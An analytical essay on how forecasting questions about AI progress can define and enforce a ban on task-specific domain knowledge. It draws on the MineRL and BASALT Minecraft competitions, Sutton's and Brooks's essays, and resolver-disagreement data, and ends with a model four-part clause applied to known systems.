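A question writer may add a clause about domain knowledge to measure how well AI systems learn in general, to predict which methods will keep improving, or only to exclude hand-written programs. These purposes need different rules. For example, reset access spoils a comparison of how well AI systems and people learn. It matters less in a forecast about methods, because anyone who trains in a simulator can use it, and it doesn't matter if the aim is only to exclude hand-written programs.

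### Does built-in knowledge matter to progress?

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known reason to care whether a system relies on hard-coded knowledge. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back. Eventually a more general method that uses more computation overtakes those programs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. If Sutton is right, a score that depends on engineered features is poor evidence about what AI will do in ten years.

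The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that people designed convolution, without which a network would need vastly more computation, and that people also design the rest of the network and collect its training data. He argues that general methods still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places, and that a fair comparison has to count both the human work and the computation.

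Sutton and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. If Brooks is right, developers will respond to a ban that covers only rewards by putting the same knowledge into the inputs or the training tasks. If Sutton is right, hand-built help should matter a lot over one or two years and much less over twenty. A question writer could test Sutton's view by asking for the best score with and without the clause at several dates, to see whether the gap closes.

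The 2021 MineRL competition, in which entrants trained agents to find a diamond in Minecraft, had a research track that banned domain knowledge and an easier track that allowed almost anything. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team X3 scored 76.97 in the research track and 442.38 in the easier one, where it hard-coded everything except chopping trees. But the easier track also had no limit on training. Its winner used 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the research track's limit, so the difference can't all be due to domain knowledge.

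### Four designs

| Design | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted and forbidden help | Forecasters see examples in advance | Somebody has to inspect the system, and new kinds of help appear |
| Separate answers for each kind of help | Forecasters needn't guess which reading will win | More to resolve, with fewer forecasters on each part |
| Panel of judges | Can handle cases that nobody foresaw | Forecasters have to predict the panel |
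| Test that makes hard-coding useless | Less need to inspect code | Somebody has to build and run the test |

The MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021 are a well-documented test of writing a rule as a list. The organisers gave entrants 60 million frames of human play and rewards for reaching milestones on the way to a diamond. They could do this and still ban "human domain knowledge" because they wanted to find methods that learn efficiently from demonstrations.

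An early version of the rules, AIcrowd's *Competition rules*, required entrants to train a model "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". (AIcrowd is the platform that hosted the competitions.) "Heavily" invites argument, and the 2020 rules dropped it. Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, gave examples instead:

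| Part of the system | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Bonus for unfamiliar states | Bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice of policy | Learned controller | Switching policy when the agent holds a certain item |
| Actions | Acting on every second step | An added action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" |
| Inputs | Stacked frames | Hand-specified edge detector |
| Pretrained models | Public models, such as ones trained on everyday photographs | Models trained on any Minecraft data |

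These examples are much easier to apply than a definition.

### How the MineRL organisers enforced their list

In the 2019 MineRL competition, limits on frames and training time were easy to enforce, but the domain-knowledge rule was not. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that entrants asked many questions about what the rule meant, and that a committee spent more hours than expected reading code for violations. All nine top teams simplified the set of actions, for example by removing ones that expert players almost never used.

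In 2020 the organisers disguised the game's actions and observations because many of the previous year's entries had split the task into parts, according to Microsoft Research's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge* (2020). A neural network turned each action into a list of 64 numbers, and did the same for observations such as the contents of the inventory. Entrants could no longer tell which numbers meant "craft a table", so they couldn't write a rule about crafting tables. For the final round, the organisers changed the disguise and the game's appearance, deleted large files that might contain trained networks, and retrained every finalist's program from scratch.

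Entrants found general-purpose ways to recover some of the information that the disguise hid, so Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) go too far in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* when they write that it "completely prevented" entrants from shaping actions and engineering features. Many entrants clustered the disguised actions in the human recordings and let the agent choose among typical examples. One team also searched the recordings for actions that people perform rarely but in most episodes, and had its program try them occasionally, without anyone on the team needing to know what the actions were.

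Teams could also infer what the agent was holding from the milestone rewards. These were 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 for a stick, 4 for a crafting table and 8 for a wooden pickaxe, so an agent with a total of 19 had made the pickaxe. Several teams divided the task into stages by total reward and trained a separate policy for each. This gave them much of the benefit of switching policies based on the agent's items, which the rules forbade. Guss and colleagues concede that entrants chose such methods because they knew the game would be Minecraft. The organisers also left the screen image undisguised.

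Retraining and code review did not catch everything in time. The original winner of the 2020 competition scored over 70, and the 2021 account of the results still listed that team first. Kanervisto and colleagues mention in a footnote that the organisers later disqualified the team for breaking the rules, which left a top score of 39.55. They don't say which rule it broke, so the violation may not have involved hard-coded domain knowledge. Either way, a forecasting question resolved on the published score would have been wrong.

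The exception for pretrained models left another gap. In 2021, the third-placed research team started from GPT-2, a small language model, and found that it learned faster than a similar network that started with random weights. GPT-2 was trained on text from web pages, some of which may well have been about Minecraft.

AIcrowd's 2021 *challenge rules* also treated domain knowledge and simulator access separately. They banned domain knowledge only in the research track, but barred entrants in both tracks from extracting extra information from the simulator.

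### Tasks chosen to defeat hand-written rewards

By contrast, BASALT, a related series of Minecraft competitions, used an environment that gave no reward. Human judges watched pairs of videos and picked the better attempt. The tasks were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals in a village and build a house in the village's style. Entrants could write their own reward functions, but it is hard to write a formula for "scenic".

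The draft rules in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) restrict access to information from the simulator. For example, they forbid entrants from reading whether the agent is in a village and using this as a reward, even if the finished agent never needs the information.

This relaxed approach avoided a lot of argument. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organizers received barely any questions about the rules. They retrained the top entries and disqualified none of them.

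None of the three winning teams relied on a hand-written reward, but hard-coding was still useful, because a task too vague for a reward formula can still contain steps that are easy to script. The 2021 winner trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things such as caves and water, then wrote a program that chose what to do next. When the network was confident that the agent was in a cave, a script threw the snowball that ended the episode. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 winner also combined scripts with trained detectors. It averaged 0.73 on a scale where two expert players scored 2.17 and 2.43.

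Human judging also adds noise. The top three teams of 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging might have changed their order.

Unseen tasks, such as the private games of ARC-AGI-3, are a stronger defence, though developers can still prepare for that kind of game. A question about a famous game could instead require the system to play a version with rearranged rooms.

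### Separate answers and panels

If the question asked for a separate answer for each of the three readings, the forecaster in the earlier Montezuma's Revenge example would enter 90%, 40% and 5% instead of a single 58%. The forecasts would then be about AI, and the writer could decide later which reading mattered most.

This design depends on disclosure by developers. *BEDD* notes that many techniques that supposedly solved the MineRL diamond task used the full game state, extensive action shaping or a simplified version of the game. It recommends that researchers state such changes and apply them equally to every method they compare. Even developers who try to list everything can overlook items, as DeepMind overlooked AlphaGo Zero's exploration noise, so a resolver still has to check the list.

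A panel, or resolution council, is better suited to cases that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty for forecasters. Suppose three members vote independently and the majority decides. If each has an 80% chance of choosing the strict reading, the panel will choose it about 90% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, so does the panel, and forecasters are no better off than with one administrator.

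The BASALT organisers' advisers made a similar judgement in 2022, when each awarded a research prize. Two chose one team, two chose another and one chose a third. This is only weak evidence that panels disagree, because picking a favourite leaves more room for taste than applying a clause. A writer can reduce disagreement with little effort by having the panel rule on several older systems and publishing the decisions before the question opens.

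### How often questions fail

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. An expert checked 100 of the questions and found that 3 should have been annulled, from which the team estimated an annulment rate of about 4%. They put Metaculus' historical rate at about 8%. The difference may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the automated questions runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

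Both figures probably understate how often a clause about domain knowledge causes trouble. The automated questions had passed a strict filter for ambiguity, and all three failures came from missing data rather than disputed wording. Many unclear questions also resolve normally, as both Montezuma's Revenge questions did, so a count of annulments misses them.

Disagreement between resolvers is a more useful measure. Bosse and colleagues gave each of their 1,499 questions to three agents built on the same model, and the agents disagreed on 131 of them, or about 9%. Two of the agents had identical instructions but disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each of them disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. Better wording can therefore reduce disagreement but probably won't eliminate it.

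A question writer can run the same kind of test on a draft by giving several people or language models the clause and descriptions of ten existing systems, then asking each which systems qualify. If their answers differ on a system, the clause needs another example.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a list with separate answers. The writer fills in the brackets and states which of the four conditions a result must meet.

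1. Play. During the scored run, no rule that people wrote specially for [the task] chose the system's actions.
2. Design. Nobody wrote, selected or tuned anything specially for [the task] in the system's structure, starting values, learning rule, inputs, actions, rewards, training tasks or surrounding software, including prompts. Help that another program produced, such as a reward written by a language model, counts as if a person had written it.
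3. Data. No stage of training, and nothing the system could look up, included other players' games of [the task or its close relatives] or advice on how to play them.
4. Access. In training and in the scored run, the system played the ordinary version of [the task] from its normal start, with only the information a human player gets. It could not save, load or copy the game, and the game did not pause for it unless it also pauses for people.

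These rules apply to all four conditions:

- The system may use the published rules of [the task], anything that only restates them, and the score or result that [the task] itself gives.
- An item meets the design condition if the developers used it unchanged on at least 20 of [a named set of tasks]. This exception doesn't cover anything that responds to a particular object, place or event in [the task].
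- The system may use notes and programs that it made from its own play. It may not use those of another system.
- If public evidence doesn't settle a condition by [a date], the resolver records it as "not shown", which counts as not met.

A writer needs only the play condition to exclude hand-written programs. A forecast about general methods also needs the design condition, and a measure of how well a system learns the task under the conditions a person faces needs all four. The number 20 is arbitrary, and a writer who has only five similar tasks should choose a smaller number.

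### The clause applied to known results

| Result | Play | Design | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Met | Probably met | Met | Not met |
| Go-Explore with engineered features | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Go-Explore with the shrunken screen, 2021 | Met | Uncertain | Met | Not met |
| GowU, Montezuma's Revenge | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Dreamer, diamond in Minecraft | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
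| GPT-6 Astra, private ARC-AGI-3 games | Met | Uncertain | Probably met | Met |
| GPT-6 Astra, Montezuma's Revenge | Uncertain | Uncertain | Almost certainly not met | Uncertain |

AlphaZero's chess-specific inputs and outputs restate the rules, so the clause allows them. The exploration noise is harder to classify because DeepMind scaled it to the typical number of legal moves, which depends on the rules but isn't itself a rule. AlphaZero fails the access condition because its search plays out moves on copies of the board. A writer who wants AlphaZero to count would need to leave that condition out.

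The shrunken-screen version of Go-Explore used the same procedure on 55 games, so the procedure itself qualifies. The 2021 result may still fail because of the treasure-room bug. If the team filtered out paths that exploited the bug, as they had in 2019, they were responding to a particular event in this game. GowU's bug detector clearly fails for the same reason.

If the task is to find a diamond, Dreamer fails the design condition because it was rewarded for 11 intermediate milestones. If the question used the benchmark's own task instead, those rewards would be allowed. The faster block-breaking would still violate the access condition unless the question also allowed the benchmark's version of Minecraft.

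For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a resolver would need to know whether OpenAI trained the model on games made to resemble the benchmark. The adapter is less of a difficulty, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its other products. For Montezuma's Revenge, decades of writing about the game almost settle the data condition. The other three conditions depend on the harness and on whether the game paused while the model chose its next action.

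Astra on ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although it started with a great deal of human knowledge. The clause tests whether a system learned a task without task-specific help. Excluding general human knowledge as well would require banning pretraining on human data, which would rule out every current language model.

### When a laboratory publishes too little

Entrants in the MineRL competition had to submit their code to be eligible for a prize. A forecasting site can't make a company do the same, and a company has little reason to reveal its training data to resolve a forecasting question.

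If a company does not disclose its methods, the best default is to treat the condition as unmet, provided that the title says "publicly shown" so that forecasters know what they are predicting. If the resolver instead gave the company the benefit of the doubt, the clause would exclude only developers who were honest about their methods. Annulling the question would discard everyone's forecasts, including those of people who had correctly predicted that the company would not disclose its methods.

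This default can push the forecast well below the chance of the achievement itself. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of reaching the required score, a 70% chance of meeting the conditions if it does, and a 30% chance of then publishing enough evidence. The forecaster gives the achievement a 56% chance, but the correct forecast for the question is about 17%. A companion question about the score alone, with no clause, would keep readers from attributing the low forecast to slow progress when the company may just not publish its evidence.

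Before recording "not shown", the resolver should send the developers specific questions about each condition. A general assurance from them isn't enough. Mhammedi and Cohan described GowU as free of domain-specific knowledge, and readers can dispute this only because their paper also describes the bug detector.

If the system succeeds on a rearranged version of the game that was created after all its training ended, that result can replace some of the missing evidence. It doesn't show whether the developers shaped rewards or loaded saved states during training, so the design and access conditions may remain unresolved.

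The resolver should also wait several months after the results deadline before settling the question, in case problems come to light. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules for BASALT let the organisers disqualify cheats at any point, "like retractions from journals". A forecasting site can't easily reverse an answer once it has scored its users, so the question should state in advance how long the resolver will wait and whether a later discovery can change the answer.
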